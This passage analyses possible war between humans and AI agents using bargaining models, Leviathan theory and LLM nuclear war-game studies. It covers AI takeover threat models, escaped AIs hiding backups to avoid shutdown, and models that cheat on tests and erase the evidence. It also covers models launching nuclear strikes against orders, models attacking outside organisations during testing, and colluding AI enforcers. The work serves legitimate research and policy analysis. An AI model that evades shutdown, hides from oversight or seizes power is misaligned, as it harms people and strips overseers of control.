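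Suppose A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. A can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Each side will accept any split that gives it more than it expects from war, so both prefer a deal to fighting when A's share is between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). This bargaining range has a width of *d*, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal.

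If the two sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, then *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60 is better for both than war. If A now holds only 0.30, it has a reason to threaten war, but B would rather hand over a bit more than 0.10 than fight. The model therefore predicts peace, but not that B will keep what it has.

Suppose that A is almost certain to win and would destroy very little by fighting, so that *p* is 0.99 and *d* is 0.01. B's share in a deal would then lie between about 0.01 and 0.02. Peace can still hold, but it leaves the weaker side almost nothing. If A were a group of AI agents and B were humanity, this loss would not show up in statistics of violent death. How bad the loss would be depends on the size of the pot. People could not feed themselves from one per cent of the world's farmland, but one per cent of the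 Sun's output would be vastly more energy than they use today.

Shared vulnerability widens the range, which also lets peace survive larger errors about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at *a* and B puts its own at *b*, they can find a deal only when (*a* + *b*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot (*d* = 0.2), both sides can be 60 per cent sure of winning and still come to terms. If it would destroy only a hundredth, they cannot agree even when each puts its chance at 51 per cent.

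### How bargaining with AI could fail

Goldstein considers AI agents that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and have about as much power as humans. He argues that such agents and humanity would be unusually likely to fight, even though both would lose by fighting.

Humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, and we can't work out an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Germs and poison gas may not harm computers. The two sides might fight over networks instead of land, and developers have little insight into how their systems would pursue a goal in unfamiliar conditions. Goldstein recognises that two equally unsure sides could still agree on the odds. But he expects AI agents to analyse evidence differently from humans, and both sides to bluff. He also thinks that people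 who see AI as a docile tool may put humans' chance of winning at 100 per cent.

Human overconfidence seems the most serious of these worries. The worry that humans and AIs would analyse evidence differently is less persuasive for language models, which learn from human writing and might draw similar conclusions from the same facts. But the two sides would not have the same facts. For example, an AI agent that found a flaw in a power grid's software could not prove it without giving the grid's owners a chance to fix it.

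Two sides that agree about the current odds of winning a war may still fight because the odds will change. Suppose humanity and a group of AI agents must divide one pot worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The agents would have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 90 per cent chance later. War at either time destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake, and the winner of a war now takes what is left of both pots.

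Humanity can expect 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 from attacking at once. If it waits, it can get at most 1.28, made up of all of the first pot and 0.28 of the second, because the agents could expect 0.72 from fighting for the second. Humanity therefore does better to attack. Yet both sides would prefer a deal that gave humanity 0.8 of each pot, since humanity would get 1.6 in total and the agents 0.4, compared with the 0.16 they could expect from war now. The agents cannot make that deal because they would gain by breaking it once they were strong. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but cannot trust each other to keep it.

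Goldstein points to scholars who think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from overtaking it, and to Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He expects the shift in power towards AI to be larger and faster, because models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Speed matters because rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift, as Fearon also argued. Humanity would be the declining power, so humans might strike first, or AI agents might do so because they expected humans to attack. Morris also worried about human attacks on the machines' equipment.

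Some deals between humans and AI agents would shift power between them. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI agents in every later dispute, while being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights, where the high ground gives an army such an advantage that neither side can safely concede it.

Goldstein's remaining worry is how a war would be fought once it started. He describes a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a side does better by choosing limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

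Schelling argued that enemies often reach such expectations without talking, by settling on focal points, which are limits that both can see and expect the other to notice. Examples include a shoreline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these limits depend on symmetry, as when an army spares the enemy's civilians partly so that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein argues that AI agents may have no civilians or cities for humans to threaten in return, and that the data centres they run on may be in human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing their own people.

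This is probably the weakest of his three arguments. AI agents that learned from human writing would know the human limits very well, and they would have valuable things to lose, such as computing clusters. But they might not have an equivalent for each kind of human loss, which would make it hard to compare their losses with ours.

### Goldstein's remedies and the limit of his model

Goldstein proposes to reduce disagreement about who would win by having researchers measure the military abilities of AI systems, study how they reach decisions, and run wargames. He would slow the shift in power by capping the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. He would create focal points by keeping civilian and military AI clearly separate. He also borrows the published "price list" that the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955, which here would match each human city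 with, say, a computing cluster. He suggests giving AI agents their own territory, such as Antarctica. Trade would raise the value of peace, and a share in democratic government might also help, because democracies almost never fight each other.

Some of these proposals work against others. Goldstein wants to make it harder for AI agents to act together, by varying their designs and giving each a strong attachment to a human nation, but a state in Antarctica would give them a government and a place to organise. A ban on self-improvement would slow the shift in power, but the two sides might fight over the ban itself. Better measurement looks like the safest proposal, though the declining side could conclude even from an accurate measurement that it should attack soon.

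Goldstein limits his argument to a "wide 'middle'" of AI capabilities. Systems much weaker than humans would pose little danger. Systems vastly stronger than humans would have no need to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. This follows from the algebra, because as *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, both the least that B would accept and the most that A would concede approach 0.

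In the discussion of Goldstein's forum post, also titled *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one reader doubted that there is a wide middle range of AI power in which neither side is helpless. If AI passes through that range in a year or two, the model describes only a short period. Another reader objected to treating humanity and AI as two unified parties. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. His reply answers the objection for AI but not for humanity. Companies and governments are competing to build AI, which makes a joint human attack on it less likely and a joint human promise to it harder to believe.

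### What AI agents could lose

A person has only one body, but an AI agent is software, so destroying the computer it runs on may only interrupt it if its files survive elsewhere. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagined an escaped AI that hides thousands of backup copies on insecure computers around the world, which would make it practically impossible to destroy. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay mostly about states that use obedient AI against each other, quotes this passage and argues that easy copying reduces the losses from conflict. It adds that nobody can enforce a promise to keep an AI out of a radar network without being able to detect it there. Undetectable attacks also weaken deterrence, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

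In Fearon's version of the bargaining model, each side has its own costs of war. If A would lose *a* and B would lose *b*, the range of deals both sides prefer to war runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. If they are evenly matched and each would lose 0.1, A's share lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If backups meant that A would lose nothing, A's share would lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A deal is still possible because B would still suffer from war, but A will demand more and there is half as much room for error.

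Backups might also make conflict less likely, because an agent that can survive an attack has less reason to attack first. Missiles on submarines reduce the incentive for a first strike in the same way. An agent that exists in only one data centre and learns that its owners plan to shut it down is closer to Schelling's householder, with a reason to act before it loses the chance. Humans face some risk in both situations, since an agent without backups may be tempted to act early, and one with many backups has less to fear if it waits and attacks later.

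Copies also need hardware to run on. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, so a backup on a laptop may survive but be unable to run. The chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, and they wear out. Replacements come from some of the most complicated factories in the world, which depend on suppliers in many countries. At present, human workers keep all of this going, so an AI agent that killed most people, or caused a war that wrecked the power grid, would soon lose much of its own capacity.

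This dependence is probably the strongest form of shared vulnerability between humans and AI today, and it does not require humans to win a fight. It differs from the gains from trade because an agent that attacked people would lose its means of running as well as a profitable customer. But it would protect people only while machines could not do the maintenance, and only from an agent that cared what happened to it after the attack. It would also protect technicians and chip engineers much better than everyone else, since an agent could harm a great many people without disrupting a power station.

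Humans and AIs are vulnerable to each other, but their losses would be very different. Humans have no backups, and an engineered virus could kill them without damaging servers, which could keep running at least until the first large power cut. Humans can cut cables and bomb data centres, but this would also harm the people who depend on those data centres.

### Parity among AI agents

AI agents of similar strength would meet more of the conditions that Boehm and Schelling describe. Each would have hardware that the others could damage, so one data centre could serve as a hostage for another. Several agents could combine against one that tried to dominate. They might also agree more easily on each side's odds of winning a conflict, if they reasoned alike and could run tests on copies of one another.

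The Metasophist considers two rival states with AI of about equal quality, and argues that a slim lead gives little reason for a surprise attack. The essay also cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that new weapons such as drone swarms may favour attackers at first and defenders later, as defenders find and close the gaps in their defences. But it also describes a less peaceful outcome, in which one state wages a long campaign of small acts of sabotage, each too minor for the victim to detect. Human saboteurs were too expensive for such a campaign, but copies of an AI would be cheap enough to make it affordable.

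Parity would also have to last. If one agent could double its abilities in a month, the others would face the same commitment problem that humanity faces with AI, and would have a reason to attack while they could. A hundred copies of one model might also behave as a single party, so an apparent balance among many agents could be a monopoly.

Even a stable balance among AI agents might not protect people. In the bands Boehm described, a weak man was safer because he had a bow and his support was worth having. Human support could also be worth having in a coalition against a dangerous AI agent if people controlled something important, such as the chip factories or the power supply. Otherwise, the agents could keep the peace among themselves and settle their disputes in ways that harmed people, as the European powers did when they divided Africa in the late nineteenth century without going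 to war with each other.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave when war could be catastrophic. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models of the time. Discover reported that they included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and that a single model played every country in each game. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 preset actions, from negotiation to starting a war. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons.

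*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in those games and extreme violence was rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games in total. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced what they intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced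 a move with a more violent one.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and in two of those cases the accident rule had turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

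Deadlines made a large difference. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four games against other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Credible threats did not prevent escalation. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other's threats as highly believable, but the game still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

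Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers whether the human taboo on nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet put it under enough pressure. The rules of his game offer a simpler explanation. In each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated further, and a big enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but territory decided the winner, and one side's gain was the other's loss. In the bargaining model, both sides gain from peace because war destroys part of what they want. Payne's players had much less reason to seek a compromise.

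A small experiment by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supports this explanation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear states, with no set goal and no fixed list of moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again in a second version where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the missing goal or the free choice of moves made their first two versions calmer than Payne's. Still, their result makes it hard to attribute the 95 per cent to the models alone.

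Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training texts. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also argue that such games provide evidence about language models and very little about human leaders. Human players differ widely too. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back.

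*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with no opponent and no score. Eight models had to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, with the country and the wording varied to produce about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and an actual strike in less than 2 per cent. This suggests that models seldom choose nuclear strikes when there is nothing to win, though the strike rate is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, which counted a long game even if it had only one strike.

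The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The difference may reflect text about each country's doctrine in the models' training data. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would be more cautious.

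Role-play can show what a model recommends under given instructions, which matters if governments consult models in a crisis. It is poor evidence of what an AI agent would do on its own behalf, because the model has nothing at stake. GPT-5.2 keeps its files and hardware even if its imaginary country loses a war. A model may also follow a story it already knows. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier.

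*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models show restraint when there is no shared vulnerability. Nine models advised a nuclear state whose rival had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent scripted nine rounds of rising tension and let the model choose only the last move. In one version the state was losing and could win only by launching, in another the two sides were level, and in a third the state was sure to win without launching. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

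| Model (English prompts) | Launches when losing | Launches when level | Launches when already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

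The prompt encouraged launching by presenting the decision as a game, stating that the leadership expected to win, and never mentioning civilians. Touchent used this framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates are therefore weak evidence that these models would recommend killing real people. The low rates are more interesting because neither the rules nor the rival gave the models any reason to hold back.

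That restraint was easy to change. Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the runs in which it was already winning. When the prompt was in Japanese, it never launched from that position, and its reasoning often mentioned the human cost. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent. Opus never launched in English when the two sides were level, but it launched in 30 per cent of such runs in Portuguese. Even in English, it launched in 90 per cent of runs when it would otherwise have lost.

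## A state monopoly on force

Rivals who deter each other have to stay dangerous and keep watching each other. A state can free them from both if it reserves force to itself, punishes attackers, and is so strong that hardly anyone expects to beat it. Pinker describes a triangle of aggressor, victim and bystander, and calls the bystander the Leviathan, after Hobbes's book. He argues that law, in which the bystander uses force to stop the other two from fighting, is better than war between them.

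### How a penalty changes the choice

Pinker explains the theory with a game he calls the pacifist's dilemma, in which two neighbours each decide whether to live in peace or attack. The numbers assigned to the payoffs are arbitrary, but their order matters.

| Your choice | Your neighbour is peaceful | Your neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 5 | −100 |
| Attack, no state | 10 | −50 |
| Attack, with a penalty | −5 | Below −50 |

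Without a state, you do better by attacking, whether or not your neighbour attacks. You get 10 instead of 5 if your neighbour is peaceful, and you lose 50 in a war instead of 100 in a defeat if your neighbour attacks. Your neighbour reasons the same way, so you both lose 50, although you would each have got 5 if you had both stayed peaceful.

Pinker then adds a government that penalises aggressors by three times what they gain from attacking. Victory is worth 5 points more than peace, so the penalty is 15 points. This lowers the value of victory to −5, which makes attacking a peaceful neighbour worse than staying at peace.

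The penalty reduces fear less directly. If the state also takes 15 points from each side in a war, each side loses 65. Someone who is certain that their neighbour will attack still does better by attacking, because they lose 65 instead of 100. But the neighbour no longer has anything to gain from attacking them, and they know it. With these numbers, peace is the better choice for anyone who thinks the chance of an attack is below about 22 per cent. Only a penalty above 50 would make peace the better choice for someone who was sure of being attacked. A moderate penalty therefore prevents attacks made out of fear only if people believe that it restrains their neighbours.

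Hobbes's third cause of quarrels, after gain and fear, was reputation. Where nobody else punishes attackers, a man who lets an insult pass may invite a robbery, so he has to hit back fast and in public. If a court will punish the robber, he can ignore the insult. Courts also end feuds that revenge would prolong. Two feuding families each feel their own losses more keenly than the other's, so each thinks the other's revenge went too far. A judge has no relatives to avenge, and few people try to take revenge on a judge. Pinker adds that restraint can become a habit, so people behave peacefully even when no police are around.

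### When states grew and when the police disappeared

Pinker tests this theory by comparing societies with and without states. He estimates that the first states cut violent death fivefold, and that the consolidation of law enforcement in Europe later cut homicide another thirtyfold. The first figure would be much smaller if he compared states only with nomadic foragers. For the second, the magazine Skeptic cites the endpoints of Eisner's series, 110 homicides per 100,000 people a year in fourteenth-century Oxford and less than 1 in mid-twentieth-century London. Oxford is a rather extreme starting point because it had so many young male students who carried knives.

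The timing of the decline fits the theory, but markets and schooling spread over the same centuries and could also explain it. The geographic pattern fits less well. Eisner has pointed out that parts of Italy had substantial state bureaucracies early on but stayed violent into the nineteenth century, while homicide fell early in the Dutch Republic, which had a weak central government.

Sudden gaps in policing are better evidence, because little else changes overnight. On 7 October 1969, Montreal's police went on strike. By the end of the day, robbers had held up six banks, crowds had looted about a hundred shops, and two men had died of gunshot wounds. Pinker, then a teenager in Montreal, writes in *The Blank Slate* that the strike ended his belief in anarchism.

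Copenhagen went without its police for much longer. The German occupiers arrested the Danish force in September 1944, and an improvised guard corps patrolled the city until the end of the war. The Norwegian jurist Johannes Andenaes reported that robberies rose from about ten a month to about a hundred, while fraud and embezzlement hardly increased. He suggested that victims of fraud usually know who cheated them, so those offenders still expected punishment. Occupation and shortages must have made crime worse too, but they don't easily explain why robbery rose so much more than fraud.

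The economics website Econlib, summarising Pinker, notes that violence also persists in failed states and among gangs that deal in contraband. A cocaine dealer can't sue a supplier who cheats him, so he needs a reputation for revenge.

### Morris on conquest

In *War! What Is It Good For?*, Ian Morris argues that such states grew out of conquest. Foragers who lost a war could often move away, but farmers would have had to abandon their fields, so the winners could absorb them. A conqueror who meant to stay then kept the peace to protect his tax revenue. The economist Mancur Olson compared such a ruler to a bandit who settles down.

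Morris estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of people in Stone Age societies died violently. He thinks the share fell to between 2 and 5 per cent in ancient empires such as Rome and Han China, then rose to between 5 and 10 per cent in the centuries when steppe nomads helped break up those empires. In the twentieth century it was 1 to 2 per cent. If he is right, violence fell when states grew and rose when they shrank, which would be much better evidence that states reduce violence than a steady decline would be. But nobody counted murders in the Roman provinces, and his starting figure is far too high for foragers if Halstead and Thomson are right.

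The peace that followed a conquest came too late for the people who died in it. Ancient writers claimed that Julius Caesar's armies killed a million people in Gaul, which later became fairly peaceful under Roman rule. Similarly, if a machine civilisation dispossessed humanity and then turned peaceful, as in Wiblin's example, the humans it had dispossessed would not enjoy that peace.

### States that kill

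The obvious objection to the Leviathan theory is that states have killed more people than any gang of robbers. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times as many as died in battle. Other scholars think his total is too high, but the Holocaust and Stalin's terror alone killed millions. In *Reality Denial*, Herman and Peterson accuse Pinker of excusing the violence of Western states in particular. States also fight larger wars than any tribe could. The blog Vridar (2019) quotes a report on a study in *Current Anthropology* which found that, as populations grow, war kills a smaller share of people but more people in total.

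Pinker replies in part that the overall rate of violent death fell even with these killings included. He also argues that a state reduces violence only if it puts its penalties in the right cells of the table. A tyrant who terrorises everyone lowers all four cells. If he takes 30 points from each, the peaceful neighbour loses as much as the aggressor and attacking is still 5 points better than peace, so his subjects are worse off but have no new reason to leave each other alone.

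Under this theory, the state must therefore be restrained as well as strong. Elections and independent courts restrain some governments. Rulers who face neither still need people to pay taxes and carry out orders, and those people can refuse. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped shooting at protesters and changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day.

### Catching and punishing an AI agent

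Law restrains an attacker if somebody detects the offence and identifies the offender, the penalty hurts, and the enforcer is stronger than any offender. The less likely punishment is, the larger the penalty has to be. With Pinker's numbers, a 15-point penalty deters an attack on a peaceful neighbour only if the attacker expects to suffer it more than a third of the time. If the state catches one attacker in five, the penalty has to exceed 25 points. Eighteenth-century England tried to make up for poor policing with terrifying punishments, including hanging for picking pockets, but people kept picking pockets. Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity.

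Violence by AI agents could be harder or easier to detect than violence by people. A victim may not notice an attack through a computer network for months, but the company that runs an agent can record every command it gives, which is more surveillance than any sheriff ever had. The records are useful only if the agent can't alter them and somebody reads them. Yudkowsky (2026) notes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that recent models usually recognise when they are being tested, and that some may cheat on a coding test and then clean up the evidence.

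Identifying the offender looks harder. Police connect a crime to a body, which has one face and one set of fingerprints and can be in only one place at a time. With an AI agent, it is unclear whether the offender is the running copy that carried out the attack, the model weights behind it, or the person who gave it the task. A copy can start again under a new name in another country, and several agents can divide an offence between them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2025 that people can complete harmful tasks by combining models that each seem safe and cannot reliably complete those tasks alone.

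A penalty may not deter an AI even if the police find the copy that attacked. Suppose a hundred copies share one goal and care about nothing else. If one attacks and the state deletes it, the group loses about a hundredth of its workforce and may keep what the attack won. The state could threaten to delete all hundred, but only if it could find them. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones also can't learn from an earlier punishment, though it might know from its training data that punishment exists.

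States have an alternative to punishment that they lack with humans, because a developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves. This works even if the model fears nothing, since it changes or removes the model instead of threatening it. But somebody has to control every copy that matters, which is no longer possible once thieves have stolen the weights or the developer has published them.

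For now, a state is much stronger than any AI agent operating in its territory. It can seize servers and cut off electricity. A superintelligence might become stronger than the state, and borders already limit the state's power. Russian authorities have long tolerated ransomware gangs that extort money from foreign companies and leave Russian ones alone, and a government could shelter useful AI agents in the same way.

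The law also protects AI agents from humans to some extent, but as property. Smashing a company's servers is a crime, but the company may delete its own agents at any time, so an agent that wanted to survive would have little reason to think the law had removed its need to defend itself. Likewise, if one company's agent wrecks another's, the second company can sue, but neither agent can go to court on its own behalf.

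### Identification and obedience by design

Better records might solve some of these problems. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, for example its safety certificates. After an incident, an investigator would know whom to question and whom to ask to shut the system down. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's registration, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and also connects it to others of the same type.

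Names have to be hard to change. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when people online can get new names for free, a community has to treat all newcomers with suspicion, because any of them might be a cheat returning under a new name. AI agents could change names far more often than people do. A tax or deposit on new identities would help, as would a rule tying each identity to a person or company with assets to lose.

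An agent planning an attack would presumably not carry its identifier. But a missing identifier would attract attention, as missing number plates do on a car, and banks or cloud companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents. Identification would then work reasonably well against agents that need ordinary commercial services. It would do little against an agent that already ran on stolen hardware or had a government behind it.

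Another proposal is to design AI agents to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when their principals tell them to. The law would place duties on the agents directly, without necessarily granting them rights. One worry behind the proposal is that AI agents might follow a would-be tyrant's illegal orders, whereas the human helpers a tyrant currently needs may refuse.

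Training AI to follow the law would avoid relying on fear to control an agent that can't be frightened. It resembles the habit of restraint that Pinker describes, except that developers would have to create the habit by training, without generations of policing behind it. It would fail in the cases that people worry about most, because a misaligned AI could know the law and obey it only while disobedience was risky. Laws also differ between countries, leave gaps, and sometimes require terrible things. Law-following AI would probably provide real protection against people misusing well-trained agents, but relying on it for protection against badly trained agents assumes that much of their training has worked.

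### Making developers answer for their agents

Medieval England had hardly any police, so the crown made neighbours responsible for each other. Under a system called frankpledge, men belonged to groups of about ten, and if one committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. Governments now treat AI in a somewhat similar way. Since they can't fine a model, they can instead fine the company that made it, which they can identify and which has money to pay.

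Two incidents in the summer of 2026 are testing this approach in the European Union. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The EU's AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews reporting.

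In early December, the European Commission was preparing full investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's annual sales, but it exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents at all, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

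These were attacks by AI agents on outside organisations, and it was easy to establish who was legally responsible because the companies came forward. If the Commission fines them for incidents they disclosed, other developers may decide it is safer to keep quiet, unless the penalty for concealment is much larger. A fine also restrains an agent only if its developer can make the next model behave better or at least keep it contained. Frankpledge had the same weakness, since a man's neighbours could watch him but could not always stop him.

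### A ban, and who would enforce it

Yudkowsky wants the law to act before anyone builds a superintelligence. He distinguishes lawful force from other violence by whether people can predict and avoid it. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest suffers an injustice, but he knows how to avoid being killed. A state monopoly on force limits the number of people he has to fear and makes them follow rules he can learn.

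Yudkowsky proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips used to train and run large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The treaty would have to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in every other country. He argues that if governments shut down only 5 per cent of AI research, everyone would die slightly later, rather than 5 per cent of the victims being saved. He also rejects private attacks on AI companies, because other companies would buy the chips, other researchers would find the missing ideas, and the violence would turn the public against the cause.

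Yudkowsky's plan has two big advantages in meeting the enabling conditions. The people it would restrain can be identified and punished, and states are stronger than any of them. He would rather police chip owners now than try to police a superintelligence later. Whether such a drastic law is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely one thinks extinction is, and critics such as Thorstad find the case that extinction is likely much weaker than Yudkowsky does.

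A bigger problem for his plan is that no state stands above those that would sign the treaty. Yudkowsky wants the great powers to enforce it together. If North Korea built a secret data centre, they would warn the country first. If diplomacy failed, they would destroy the building with conventional weapons, even though North Korea has about 50 nuclear bombs. He insists on stating this threat plainly because vague threats can cause wars. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite warnings as weakness, and Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990.

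Yudkowsky cites as a precedent the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated because both feared a nuclear war. These agreements have worked better than many people expected in the 1960s, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But North Korea is one of the nine, and a single violator is enough to defeat a treaty that needs every country to comply. Advanced chips may be easier to control than uranium because so few factories make them, though that advantage will shrink if researchers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

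No stronger power could enforce the treaty against the United States or China. An air strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war between nuclear powers. The treaty would then depend on each power holding back because it feared the other or the technology. This could still work. Pinker acknowledges that world government has always been a fantasy, but cites peacekeepers and international organisations as evidence that even lightly armed third parties can lower the risk of war. Morris gives more credit to heavily armed ones, and argues that Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 acted as the world's police. Neither kind of third party has had to stop a great power from building something its leaders thought would decide the next century.

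### If the enforcers are AI

Human police may be too slow to deal with AI agents that act in milliseconds and copy themselves. Other AI agents could monitor network traffic continuously, and could outnumber offenders if the state had more computers than the offenders did. Policing by AI might satisfy all the enabling conditions among AI agents. The enforcers would understand the offences and could threaten penalties that matter to an AI agent, such as cutting off its electricity.

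An enforcer built from the same model as the offender may not be impartial, though. If both have the same hidden goal, the enforcer may not recognise the offence, or may join in. A state could use several models from different developers to check each other, but the models would need to differ in ways that matter to humans, not just in coding style.

Human safety would also depend on what the enforcers wanted from humans. The settled bandit in Morris's account protects farmers because he lives off them. An AI police force that ran its own power stations would not need anyone's taxes. It might suppress fighting among AI agents because the fighting damaged equipment, but ignore crimes against people because those damaged nothing it needed. It would also have no conscripts who might change sides, as the Romanian army did, so someone would have to train it to refuse certain orders. Law-following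 AI seems most valuable here, because a state that replaces its soldiers and officials with obedient machines loses one of the oldest checks on state killing.

### Experiments on authority among AI agents

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang et al., 2024) tested whether language models would create a ruler for themselves. Nine agents, all run by GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, each began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent, or give something away. The stronger agent usually won a fight. The victim of a robbery could resist, or could submit to the robber permanently in return for protection. If an agent submitted, all its subordinates also came under the robber's rule.

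In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this took 21 days. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39 per cent of all actions before there was a single ruler to 4 per cent afterwards, and resisted robberies fell from 31 per cent to 1. Farming rose from 48 per cent to 74, and offers to trade rose from 13 per cent to 23. Agents accepted about three in ten of these offers both before and after, and they never gave anything away.

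The rules produced part of this result. Submission was permanent, and subordinates could not resist a robbery by their superior, so some resistance was bound to end once everyone had submitted. The researchers also told the agents to look after their own interests and said that superiors were expected to protect their subordinates. GPT-3.5's training data very likely included summaries of Hobbes as well. The experiment shows that a model can act out Hobbes's theory when the rules favour it, which is weak evidence that AI agents with real interests would do the same.

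The result also depended on some settings. One setting, top-p, limits a model to its more probable answers. At a top-p of 0.5, the agents only robbed or resisted, and a ruler emerged late or never. With top-p close to 1, they invented actions such as "party" and "inherit". Agents normally remembered their last 30 events, but when they could remember only one day, they took over 90 days on average to unite under a ruler. They kept picking fights until they ran out of resources, presumably because they had forgotten how earlier fights ended. Changing the number of agents, or how aggressive and greedy the prompt said they were, made little difference.

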